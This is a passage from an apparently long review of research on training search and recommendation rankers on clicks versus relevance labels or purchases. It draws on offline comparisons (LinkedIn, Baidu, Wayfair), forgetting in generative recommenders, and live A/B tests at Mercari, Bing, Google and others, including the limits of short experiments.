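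Limiting optimisation can also make up for an imperfect proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves "Goldilocks' law", which states that a sufficiently constrained optimiser can improve on the status quo using a proxy that would lead a very capable optimiser to disaster. Stopping early helps whenever the goal first rises and then falls, as in the recommender with four attributes. It doesn't help when optimising the proxy lowers the goal from the start. With w = 3 and a correlation of −0.5, for example, even slight selection on the proxy lowers expected relevance, and more selection lowers it further. Telling these situations apart, or knowing when to stop, requires some measurement of the goal itself.

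These results do not predict how much relevance or utility a particular company loses. Many of them describe limits that no deployed system reaches, such as a vanishing top fraction or a penalty that shrinks to zero. The others depend on quantities that are rarely known, and modest changes in them can reverse the conclusion. If the correlation between relevance and attractiveness were −0.2 rather than −0.5, the proxy R + 3A would select items 0.27 standard deviations above average in relevance instead of 0.38 below. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined are a small start. For search, the most direct evidence comes from asking human graders to judge a model's top results before and after it is trained on clicks.

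## Offline comparisons of models trained on relevance and on clicks

An ideal test would take a ranker trained on relevance, fine-tune a copy of it on clicks, and have people grade the top results of both. Published studies usually do only part of this. LinkedIn trained models on both targets but graded them with another model. Researchers working with Baidu's data had human grades, but their click-trained models had not first been trained on relevance. Most of these studies are offline comparisons, which score models on stored queries and logs without showing the results to users.

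### LinkedIn's two targets

Borisyuk and colleagues compared two models for LinkedIn's people search, one trained only on relevance and the other on engagement. Both took a query and a member's profile as input. The relevance-only model did about as well as chance at predicting whom a searcher would follow, and only a little better at predicting connection requests, with an AUROC of 0.558 compared with 0.727 for the engagement model. The gap was much smaller for predicting which profiles a searcher would read for a long time (0.605 against 0.676). Relevance therefore helps somewhat in predicting long reads, but hardly at all in predicting follows. The test scored both models on engagement alone, so it doesn't show whether the engagement model had become worse at relevance.

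LinkedIn's job search provides scores for both relevance and engagement, because its small ranker learns from a specialist model for each. Walmart and the Chinese shopping site Taobao also train on both kinds of target together. Borisyuk and colleagues compared two starting points for LinkedIn's small ranker.

| Model | Relevance (NDCG@10) | Click prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Small ranker, started from a general open model | 0.9088 | 0.6574 |
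| Small ranker, started from a relevance-trained model | 0.9150 | 0.6704 |
| Larger specialist for that target | 0.9484 | 0.6772 |

Starting from the relevance-trained model improved both scores. Borisyuk and colleagues explain that a small model has limited capacity and struggles to learn from two teachers in one stage, so training on relevance first helps with both. The comparison varied only the starting point, so it can't show how much the small weight kept on relevance contributed.

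The joint stage probably still reduced relevance somewhat. Among LinkedIn's relevance-only rankers, one that read full job adverts scored 0.9432 on NDCG@10, and a smaller version that read summaries scored 0.9218. If the relevance-trained starting model scored in that range on the same test, training it on engagement as well lowered its score by between 0.007 and 0.028. The loss is modest, but LinkedIn was trying to prevent it, and a company that fine-tuned on engagement alone might lose more.

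All of these relevance scores come from the same judge model that supplied the training labels. A ranker that copied the judge's mistakes would score well, so the scores measure agreement with LinkedIn's written policy as the judge applies it. They are more useful for comparing LinkedIn's own models than for showing what people would think of the results.

There were also small trade-offs in predicting different kinds of engagement. When LinkedIn put 80 per cent of the engagement model's training weight on clicks and applications, instead of weighting five actions equally, the model's AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.677 for clicks and from 0.796 to 0.804 for applications. It fell from 0.928 to 0.914 for jobs that users marked as a bad fit, and from 0.948 to 0.943 for dismissals.

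Adding engagement labels to training does not always reduce relevance. An earlier stage of LinkedIn's people search picks about a thousand candidates from the whole membership. LinkedIn added signals such as network distance and profile popularity to this stage and trained it on relevance and engagement labels together. Relevance rose from 0.78 to 0.79 on NDCG@10, and click AUROC from 0.595 to 0.603. Because the signals and the engagement labels were added together, the improvement in relevance may have come from the signals.

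### Baidu's clicks and expert grades

Baidu has released records of more than 1.2 billion searches, along with about 7,000 queries whose results experts graded from 0 to 4. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* used part of this data to train many rankers on clicks and then tested them on the expert grades. It compared them with BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the query words they contain, gives rarer words more weight, and adjusts for document length. The paper left BM25's two settings at common default values.

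| Ranking method | DCG@10 on expert grades |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Best click-trained model using keyword features, including BM25 | 7.81 |
| Best click-trained model using features from a language model | 8.23 |
| Best language model trained from scratch on clicks | 8.48 |
| BM25 alone | 9.54 |

BM25 beat every click-trained model, including those that had BM25 scores among their inputs. The models with that input could have matched BM25 by sorting on it alone, but training on clicks led them to rank differently.

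Better click prediction didn't reliably improve ranking either. For models with keyword features, one correction for position reduced the cross-entropy loss on clicks from 0.247 to 0.228, but DCG@10 fell from 6.76 to 6.70. For models with language-model features, the same correction reduced the loss from 0.221 to 0.213 and raised DCG@10 only from 7.55 to 7.64. Another correction improved click prediction almost as much for these models but lowered DCG@10 to 7.44. The form of the training objective mattered more than any of these corrections. Models trained to order the results on a page did better than models trained on the same clicks to predict each one separately.

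These results show that a model's success on clicks can differ from its success on expert grades, and the gap is large enough to need an explanation. They do not show a relevance-trained model drifting, because the click-trained models were never trained on relevance.

### Why the click-trained models did so badly

The models learned from the top ten results that users saw, but the experts graded test documents drawn from the top thousand candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. Nearly everything in a top ten probably contains the query's words, so word matching would help little in predicting which of the ten people click, though it would help a great deal in separating a reasonable result from the candidate ranked 800th. A click-trained model could therefore learn to give word matching little weight, which would explain why including BM25 as an input helped so little. Most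 of the queries differed too, as only 12.7 per cent of the graded ones appeared in the training data.

Another theory was that the quality of Baidu's existing ranker caused the result. A common way to correct for position is a two-tower model, in which one network scores relevance, another scores position, and the sum of their scores determines the predicted probability of a click. The company uses only the relevance network for ranking. If the existing ranker already puts the most relevant results at the top, the position network might learn the effect of relevance on clicks, leaving the relevance network with little to learn.

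de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, found no evidence of this on Baidu's data. The standard two-tower model reached an NDCG@10 of 0.375, and two proposed remedies lowered it to 0.369 and 0.366. The model also did no worse on queries that Baidu's ranker already handled well, although the theory predicts that it should.

de Haan and Hager also trained a ranker on the expert grades themselves, testing it on queries held out from its training. It reached an NDCG@10 of 0.539 and a DCG@10 of 10.95, compared with 7.62 for the two-tower model, from about a tenth as many examples. On this scale, BM25 covers roughly two-thirds of the distance from random order to the expert-trained ranker, and the best click-trained language model covers about two-fifths.

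The whole gap cannot be attributed to training on clicks instead of grades. The expert-trained ranker also used a different learning algorithm, and its training documents came from the same broad pool as the test documents, whereas the click-trained models were trained only on documents Baidu had shown to users. The expert-trained ranker's advantage was largest on queries that Baidu's ranker handled badly. De Haan and Hager suggest that users may never have seen the best documents for those queries, and so could not have clicked them.

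Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, examined the mathematics of two-tower models, which predict

P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score)

where σ turns any number into a probability. In an invented example, result A always appears first and draws clicks 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a total score of 2. Result B always appears second and draws clicks 50 per cent of the time, for a total of 0. If the score for first position is set at 0, A's relevance score is 2. But B might have a relevance score of 1 in a position worth −1, or a relevance score of 3 in a position worth −3. Both accounts fit the clicks perfectly, yet they disagree about which result is better.

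More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Hager and colleagues show that the training data must include the same result in different positions, or sufficiently similar results across positions. They also show that a good existing ranker introduces no bias if the model describes user behaviour correctly, but can amplify the model's errors if they are related to where results appear. Such errors seem a more likely problem at Baidu than too little overlap in results between positions, since *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* found that four different methods gave similar estimates of how much position mattered.

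### Frequent and rare queries

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) make a more balanced comparison in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* They trained the same kind of language model either on clicks or on relevance labels written by a larger language model. They tested both against human grades, using private data from Baidu and public data from Sogou, another Chinese search engine. The table gives NDCG@10 for the click-correction method and the labelling method they chose for their main comparison.

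| Queries | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, model labels | Sogou, clicks | Sogou, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Middling | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.859 | 0.889 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.606 | 0.631 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Rankers trained on a language model's relevance labels did better overall, but those trained on clicks did slightly better on frequent queries. For the first result on frequent Sogou queries, the advantage of training on clicks was large, with an NDCG@1 of 0.923 against 0.833. Yu and colleagues argue that a search engine usually finds plenty of on-topic pages for a frequent query, so it mainly has to pick the most authoritative or best made. Many people's clicks carry information about these qualities that a language model may miss when reading the text. Rare queries have few clicks to learn from, and the main difficulty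 is still finding a page on the right topic.

The overall gap on Baidu's data was 0.025, far smaller than the 0.164 between de Haan and Hager's models. This fits the explanation based on document pools, because Yu and colleagues' graded Baidu documents came from the top 50 candidates, which are closer to what users see than documents from the top thousand. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the quality of the labels.

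They also tested whether click data lacks examples of irrelevant documents. They found ten documents that had appeared in Sogou's results without ever being clicked, and checked by hand that they were irrelevant. Adding such documents to the training data helped the click-trained model to separate relevant from irrelevant results and to grade the relevant ones more finely. It could harm the model trained on labels, which began to focus on the easy distinction and got worse at the finer ones. Ten documents are very few, but the result suggests that some of the relevance missing from click-trained models can be restored with little effort.

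### A click log that improved relevance

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Generalizable Semantic Product Search by Text Similarity Pre-training* that training on click data improved a language model's agreement with human judgements. They worked with search data from the furniture retailer Wayfair, where about 80 per cent of each month's queries are new. They collected a million pairs of queries that had led shoppers to the same product, and trained the model to treat the two queries in each pair as similar in meaning. The rank correlation between the model's similarity scores and three experts' judgements of 1,056 query pairs rose from 0.467 to 0.546.

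Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned this model and five others on about 31 million pairs, each made up of a query and a product the shopper had added to the cart. They tested all six on a public set of graded furniture searches. The model trained on co-clicked queries scored 0.7866 on NDCG@50, compared with 0.7775 for the model it started from, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over the best general-purpose model, which scored 0.7830, was not significant, and the general-purpose model scored higher on the top result alone (0.7969 against 0.7919).

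The gain is therefore small, and it comes from an unusual use of clicks. Most click training teaches a model to rank one product above another. Here the clicks served as evidence that two queries mean much the same thing, and this evidence depends less on position or attractive photographs. Liu and colleagues also sampled evenly among the popular products for each query, to reduce the influence of what the site had shown most. The language model had no earlier training in furniture relevance to lose, so clicks could teach it a good deal about what shoppers mean.

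Even this study shows possible distortion. For all six models, products that had appeared in the cart data scored worse than products that had not. For example, the co-click model's NDCG@50 on queries it had seen in training was 0.748 for products in the cart data and 0.792 for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had pulled the cart products towards the queries that led to purchases and away from other queries they also suited. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different products and there are no relevance scores from before the cart stage, which every model went through.

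### What could reconcile the results

The effect of training on clicks depends largely on what the model has already learned. Click data can teach a general language model something about relevance, as it did at Wayfair, but it can also make a model already trained on good relevance labels worse at judging relevance, as probably happened at LinkedIn. These findings are compatible because they compare click training with different alternatives.

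How clicks are filtered also matters. Adding an item to the cart is stronger evidence of interest than clicking on it, and Baidu's engineers got much closer agreement with human graders after they corrected clicks for behaviour such as time on the page. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* used only clicks and positions, although Baidu's release also includes reading time and returns to the results page. Some filters discard a lot of data. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) dropped Baidu sessions without a click in the top ten. In the sample that *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* analysed, only 46.6 per cent of sessions had any click, so this rule would remove more than half of them. Those users may have found their answer in a summary on the results page, or found nothing worth opening.

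"Relevance" also means different things in different tests. On the scale Yu and colleagues used, a grade of 2 means basic relevance, while grades of 3 and 4 also reflect timeliness and authority. That scale gives some credit for qualities that clicks on frequent queries help to reveal. Wayfair's test set had only three grades, for relevant, partly relevant and irrelevant products, so a sofa earned no extra credit for being well made. A model that learned to favour better products could score better on the first kind of scale and worse on the second, with no change in how well it served people.

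### Models that forget how to write

Offline tests measure forgetting, the loss of general ability, more easily than a loss of relevance or user utility. Some recommenders give each product a short code and train a language model to write the code of the next product a person will choose. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model this way on sequences of products that people had reviewed on Amazon. Before this training, the model averaged 35.7 per cent across eight tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Within 2,000 training steps, its average had fallen to about 15 per cent, which a model can get on these tests by guessing or always giving the most common answer. It scored zero on tests that required a written answer.

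Averaging the finished model's parameters with the original ones did not restore both abilities, so Verma and colleagues intervened during training. Their method, also called ORBIT, tracks the share of parameters that have changed sign since the start. Whenever that share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.75 per cent, the method replaces every language parameter with the average of its current and original values.

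On sports products, this gave an average text score of 29.0 per cent, about two-thirds of the way from the score for guessing back to the original model's score. But the chance that the correct next product appeared in the model's top ten fell from 3.76 to 2.58 per cent, a drop of nearly a third. The peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also twenty times higher for the unprotected model than for the one trained with ORBIT, so some of the contrast may come from gentler training. A version of Gemma four times as large lost its text ability just as completely without protection, but with protection it kept more of both its text and recommendation abilities.

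Training for relevance can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?*, Fu, Katevas and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the codes of documents that answer a query, using two standard research collections and no business metric. On ordinary encyclopaedia text, the perplexity of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 32 to 6,956 within 25 updates and reached about 54,000 by the end of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between.

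Their remedy, SpeakGR, adds a second training task in which the model continues ordinary text and a KL penalty keeps its next-word probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. On the web-search collection, this reduced the model's KL distance from the original on encyclopaedia text from 8.1 to 1.5, while the share of queries with a correct document in the top ten fell only from 63.9 to 63.5 per cent. On the other collection, that share fell from 74.0 to 65.8 per cent, but a version that adjusts the penalty as the model drifts brought it back to 72.9 per cent. Perplexity remained well above its original level in both cases, so the remedy only partly limits the damage.

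Fu and colleagues also tried ORBIT's approach on the same model. A strict threshold of 0.7 per cent preserved the model's language ability better than SpeakGR did, but only 19.8 per cent of web-search queries had a correct document in the top ten. With a loose threshold of 10 per cent, the model still retrieved well but lost most of its language ability.

Neither study shows a loss of relevance. Verma and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the next product and didn't check whether its recommendations suited the person's needs. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the model became good at finding relevant documents while losing the ability to write.

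### What stored data cannot show

A model that predicts an action well from past logs may not produce more of that action when it chooses what people see. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) compares three rankers for the "similar items" panel of the Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus, one trained to predict clicks, one additions to the cart and one orders. Each learned from 3 million product displays, with the same inputs available. The retailer then tested the three rankers live for twelve days, while a fourth group of users saw products sorted only by how closely they were linked in other shoppers' visits.

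The click-trained ranker did not significantly increase clicks over that simple ordering, probably because shoppers' visits already reflected what people tend to click. The order-trained ranker slightly reduced clicks but increased purchases, and it raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click-trained ranker did. The order-trained ranker's most important inputs included recent sales and whether the shopper had seen the item before, while the click-trained ranker relied more on ratings and traffic.

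Clicks led to products that were new to the shopper about equally often under all three rankers, which suggests that the order-trained ranker was not just bringing back products shoppers had already decided to buy. The test shows that clicks are a poor substitute for orders at this retailer, but it doesn't show which ranker gave the closest matches, because nobody graded the recommendations for relevance.

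Logs also omit much of what happens after a click, since much of it takes place on other websites. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* notes that Baidu's released data does not record the order in which a user clicked several results, and that even the last click may not be the user's final choice. The paper therefore ignores clicks in its analysis of Baidu's data and uses only how far down the page people looked.

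Experts can grade documents that nobody clicked, but their grades can't show how users would have reacted to a different results page. A fixed log also can't show what happens after deployment, when the ranker's choices affect later clicks, sellers adjust their titles to suit the ranker, and dissatisfied users start searching elsewhere.

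## Randomised tests in live search engines, shops and feeds

An A/B test can show what people do when they see a new ranking. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they see, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference. This result covers only the outcomes the company measures, for the people in the test and while it runs. The test doesn't show which part of a new version made the difference, or whether a higher count is good for users.

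Companies tend to publish tests of systems they later adopted. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering* (Watanabe, Shido and colleagues, July 2026) is an exception. It describes three live tests at the Japanese marketplace Mercari, including two that failed.

### Mercari's three rounds

Mercari is an app with 23 million monthly users where individuals sell things to each other, mostly one item per listing. For one set of recommendations on the home screen, a retrieval model picks 500 items for each user, a reranker puts them in order, and the app shows up to 50. In all three tests, the control group saw items in the retrieval model's order, without reranking, so the results measure the whole effect of adding a reranker.

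In Round 1, engineers trained a small neural network to predict taps, using the standard cross-entropy loss for clicks. The network's inputs were numerical summaries of the user and the item, plus the item's freshness. The test ran for two weeks with about 2.1 million users in each group. More sessions included a tap on the recommendations, but purchases through the recommendations fell by an eighth.

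The team suspected that the model had too little information about each item to distinguish what people would buy from what they would only tap. For Round 2 they added summaries of each item's photographs and text. The new model predicted taps better offline, and in the live test it gained more taps and lost more purchases. Mercari deployed neither model.

| Round | Training target | Sessions with a tap | Transactions per user | Buyer conversion rate |
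|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taps | +5.1% | −12.6% | −11.5% |
| 2 | Taps, with image and text inputs | +9.2% | −18.6% | −15.5% |
| 3 | Graded label from view to purchase | +17.6% | +19.2% | +21.0% |

Both tap-trained models showed more expensive items and more items in poor condition than the control. The Round 1 model showed 35 per cent more items priced at ¥10,000 or above and 48 per cent more in "bad" condition, and the Round 2 model showed 18 and 37 per cent more. Going by past sales, the items shown in both rounds were also about 10 per cent less likely to sell within a week of listing. Users may tap on an item such as a battered designer handbag because it is interesting to look at, even if they would never buy it.

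Users dropped out late in the path to purchase. The time they spent on item pages and the rate at which they liked items held steady or rose slightly. But of the users who liked an item from these recommendations, 2.99 per cent went on to start a purchase under the Round 1 model, compared with 3.69 per cent in the control group. Correcting taps for time spent on the page, as Baidu did with clicks, would probably not have helped, because users stayed and looked. The mistake was to treat interest as a sign of intent to buy. A model that predicted interest more accurately made the loss worse, much as the theory of sign reversal would suggest.

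### The graded label and the ranking loss

Mercari could have trained on purchases alone, but they are rare. In the training sample for Round 3, 30.8 per cent of the items had a tap and only 1.28 per cent a purchase within seven days. The engineers therefore gave each item the highest grade that applied:

| Grade | What the user did |
|---|---|
| 4 | Bought the item within seven days |
| 3 | Liked it, or used the recommendations on its page |
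| 2 | Expanded the description |
| 1 | Tapped and stayed for at least three seconds |
| 0 | None of these |

They also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy judges each prediction separately, whereas the new loss, LambdaRank, compares pairs of items from the same session. When item i has a higher grade than item j, the pair adds

|ΔNDCG| × log(1 + e^(−c(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

to the loss, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores and c is a constant. The logarithm has the same form as the comparison loss for chatbot reward models. The weight in front of it, |ΔNDCG|, is the change in NDCG if the two items swapped places, so the mistakes that do most damage to the ranking count most.

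With the common gain formula 2^g − 1, a purchase has a gain of 15 and a three-second view has a gain of 1. Ranking a viewed item first and a purchased one second is therefore weighted 14 times as heavily as ranking an ignored item first and a viewed one second. Under the old tap label, the viewed and purchased items both counted as 1, so the label did not train the model to rank the purchased item higher.

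The Round 3 model raised purchases and also gained more taps than either model trained on taps alone. Mercari put it into production. However, the change from −18.6 to +19.2 per cent can't be attributed to the label and loss alone, because Mercari had meanwhile upgraded the retrieval model. The old one was trained on sequences of purchases, and the new one also on views and likes. Both groups in Round 3 used the new model, so the comparison within that round is fair, but its baseline differed from that of Rounds 1 and 2. A tap-trained reranker may have had more purchases to lose when it reordered a list based on purchases.

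To separate these effects, Watanabe and colleagues trained three rerankers offline on the same 44.3 million examples, with the same inputs and network. The table gives their NDCG@10 when taps, purchases or the graded label define a good result. The purchase column covers only the 5 per cent of sessions with a purchase.

| Trained on | Taps | Purchases | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
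| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.685 |
| Graded label, with ranking loss | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

With everything else fixed, the graded target improved the ranking of purchases by 0.024 over the tap target. The model trained on purchases alone ranked purchases better still but was much worse at ranking taps, and Mercari also wants the home screen to encourage browsing. The graded model's small lead on taps hints that the ranking loss itself helped, but the experiment changed the label and loss together, so it can't separate their effects. The table also has no row for the retrieval model's own order, so it doesn't reproduce the central live result, in which a tap-trained reranker did worse on purchases than no reranker.

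### How far the Mercari result reaches

Mercari credits a purchase to whichever part of the app first led the user to the item. If the reranker stops showing someone a lamp, but they find it through search and buy it, Mercari credits the sale to search instead of the recommendations, and its total sales don't fall. Watanabe and colleagues report only purchases credited to the recommendations, so the loss across the whole marketplace could have been much smaller than 12.6 per cent.

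The rules for crediting purchases to clicks also affect training. *Click A, Buy B* (2025) describes shoppers who click one product and buy another. A recommender that credits the last click may then treat the clicked product itself as a success. In a two-week live test, a model that accounted for such cases raised the company's main business metric by 0.25 per cent over a recommender trained on last clicks.

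Mercari's tests lasted at most 14 days, too short to show whether buyers came back. Purchases are also a business metric, and nobody asked users whether they were happier with what they saw or graded the items for relevance. Some people may have enjoyed browsing expensive things they had no plan to buy. The best evidence that the tap models served people worse is indirect. Those models showed more goods in bad condition, and people who had looked at the items and liked them were less likely to buy them. Watanabe and colleagues caution that results may differ between a shop with a stable catalogue and a marketplace where listings come and go.

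### Other live tests from 2025 and 2026

The US retailer Target found a milder conflict between clicks and purchases. Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels*, compared several search rankers with the existing system for two weeks, giving each 5 per cent of traffic. Two of the rankers had the same inputs but different training labels. One used the company's existing mix of clicks, additions to the cart and purchases. The other weighted each type of action by the ratio of purchases to actions of that type, so if the logs held one purchase for every 20 clicks, a click counted as a twentieth of a purchase.

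| Queries | Clicks, existing label | Conversion, existing label | Clicks, purchase-weighted label | Conversion, purchase-weighted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | +2.70% | +4.39% | +2.92% | +5.27% |
| Middling | +0.52% | +2.87% | −2.25% | +2.56% |
| Rare | −0.21% | +1.89% | −2.23% | +1.88% |

For frequent queries, clicks and purchases rose together. For middling and rare queries, which make up two-thirds of search traffic, the purchase-weighted ranker reduced clicks but raised purchases. Judging it by clicks alone on those queries would have meant rejecting a ranker that increased purchases. The conflict shows up only when the query groups are separated, because the ranker raised the click rate across all queries by 1.46 per cent. However, on middling and rare queries it brought no visible extra purchases compared with the ranker trained on the existing label. Gaydhani and colleagues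 tested each ranker against the old system, not against the other, so small differences between the two may be chance.

The test at Digitec Galaxus also found a conflict between clicks and sales, as the order-trained ranker lost some clicks but led to much higher sales. Weiss and colleagues add that earlier tests at the retailer gave consistent results across countries and most types of product. They had also found that more click data no longer improved the click-trained model, so a lack of data doesn't explain its weak sales. They did not report a collapse in purchases with that model like the one with Mercari's tap models.

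Training on clicks can also increase sales. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) reports an eight-day test on Taobao in June 2025, during a major sales event. The model, which narrows the candidates before the final ranking, learned only from clicks. It raised the click rate by 0.57 per cent, the conversion rate by 4.59 per cent and the value of goods sold by 7.57 per cent. The paper attributes this to training data that included products shoppers never saw. Taobao's system chooses what to show partly by expected sales, so a model that learns to tell displayed products from undisplayed ones also learns something about what sells. This explanation is untested in the paper, but it would fit the contrast with Mercari, whose tap models trained only on items that users had seen.

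The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two generations of a shopping recommender and also describes clicks and later outcomes rising together. In one part of the app, the click rate rose by 3.01 per cent, the value of goods sold by 3.39 per cent, and the share of users still active after 30 days by 0.05 per cent. The new version changed much more than the training target, so the result shows only that these measures can improve together.

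Engagement sometimes changes a lot with little effect on other measures. *VCG* (2026) describes a four-week test of an online shop's video feed in which a new system chose videos by their closeness in meaning. The measure of videos watched to the halfway point rose by 50 per cent (margin of error 22 to 78 per cent), but revenue and retention stayed about level.

Relevance can also improve without visibly affecting engagement. In *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com*, Agapaki and Gill (2026) trained a search model for IKEA in Canada to avoid near misses, such as a black sofa for the query "white sofa". On real queries, the share of top-ten products from the right category rose from 73.4 to 76.0 per cent. A two-week live test on queries of three or more words then found no significant difference in clicks, additions to the cart or other engagement. They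 point out that most of the popular searches they examined end without a click more than half the time, and that people may find what they need on the results page. If clicks respond so little to better relevance, a similar test could easily miss a small loss of relevance too.

### Bing's ranking bug

The clearest live case of relevance falling while business metrics rose came from a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant compared with the results around them.

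At the time, Bing's executives judged the search engine by its share of all queries and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose a person has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in all. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.4, the total rises to 24. If the person then gets frustrated and cuts back to eight sessions, the total drops to 19.2. A short test would show the increase but could easily end before the decline. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user, since satisfied people come back. They also recommend trying to reduce queries per session, as long as users still complete their tasks.

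Bing later worsened its results on purpose to find out whether users would leave, which the bug had not shown. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In another case that Kohavi and colleagues describe, users who had encountered a serious bug had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later.

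Both Bing cases show what happens after relevance falls, but they don't show that training on clicks makes it fall, since one loss was accidental and the other deliberate. They do show that a company choosing rankers by number of queries or revenue could have chosen a much worse one.

### Google's adverts and Facebook's notifications

Adding adverts to a results page usually brings in more money at first. Google wanted to know whether people then learn to ignore adverts, a habit known as ad blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not answer this. Seasonal changes and other updates altered the immediate effect of the adverts, which could hide the slower change in people's habits.

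Once the test was over, Google showed both groups the same adverts. If people who had seen more or worse adverts for three months still clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, Google showed the new version to a new random set of browsers each day. The people using them saw the same adverts that day as the long-term group, but had formed their habits under the old version.

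Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that across ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. People became more or less willing to click depending on how relevant the earlier adverts had been and how good the pages behind them were. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to give more weight to satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

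*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's data scientists, describes a year-long Facebook experiment in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users visited less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and after a year both their use and their satisfaction were higher than in the comparison group. The notifications were both fewer and more relevant, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

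A high click rate can also be misleading because someone who opens an app every hour will click on many notifications but would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram switched from choosing notifications by predicted click rate to choosing them by how much they were likely to change what a user did. It sent far fewer notifications and saw no fall in engagement.

### Why short tests favour fast proxies

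Sigerson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, report that typical tests last from three days to three months. An earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most tests ended within two weeks. Clicks respond on the first day, but habits take longer to change. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily visitors.

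If such an effect approaches its limit exponentially, as Google's advert effects roughly did, and reaches half its final size in 30 days, the share visible after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/30), or 15 per cent after a week, 28 per cent after two weeks and 88 per cent after three months. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect at 28 per cent of its final size takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect. A two-week test can therefore be large enough to confirm a gain in clicks but far too small to detect a loss of returning users.

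Running the test for longer lets the slow effect grow, but it may not reduce the noise. Kohavi and colleagues found that uncertainty about the click rate shrinks as a test continues, while uncertainty about sessions per user hardly changes over a month. The number of visits varies more between users as the test goes on, which cancels out the benefit of the new users who join. Reducing the uncertainty about sessions per user therefore requires more users per day.

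Some apparent gains in clicks are measurement errors. Kohavi and colleagues describe a change that appeared to increase clicks because it slowed pages slightly, which gave browsers more time to send the record of each click.

Nonetheless, the workshop's experts mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects have the same sign. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests, and Kohavi and colleagues found no Microsoft experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Sigerson and colleagues also suspect that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories. But Netflix's comparison would have missed a reversal like Facebook's, which took a year. The experts also said that reversals are more common in pricing, in aggressive charging in games, and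 in changes to content quality or relevance signals. A low overall rate of reversals is therefore only limited reassurance about rankers that trade relevance for clicks.

Engagement can also be a good guide to whether people return. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and that those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. The comparison feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the tests don't isolate the effect of engagement. The tests also don't show whether the people who stayed were better off.

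One response is to train on behaviour that takes longer to appear than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a recommender trained partly on whether people came back to the same content. Clicks on revisited content rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, and the gain was larger for revisits within a week than for same-day revisits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) used observational data from Pinterest and found that clicks were a positive predictor of lasting engagement before adjusting for how much a person had seen, but a negative one afterwards. Saves remained a positive predictor. Because these data didn't come from a randomised test, the result may partly reflect what kinds of people click a lot.

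A recommender may also learn from the test itself. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed more interest in celebrity videos than the recommender had estimated, and that it then showed users more of them. A one-week test would have measured the initial rise but missed the lasting change in what the recommender showed people.

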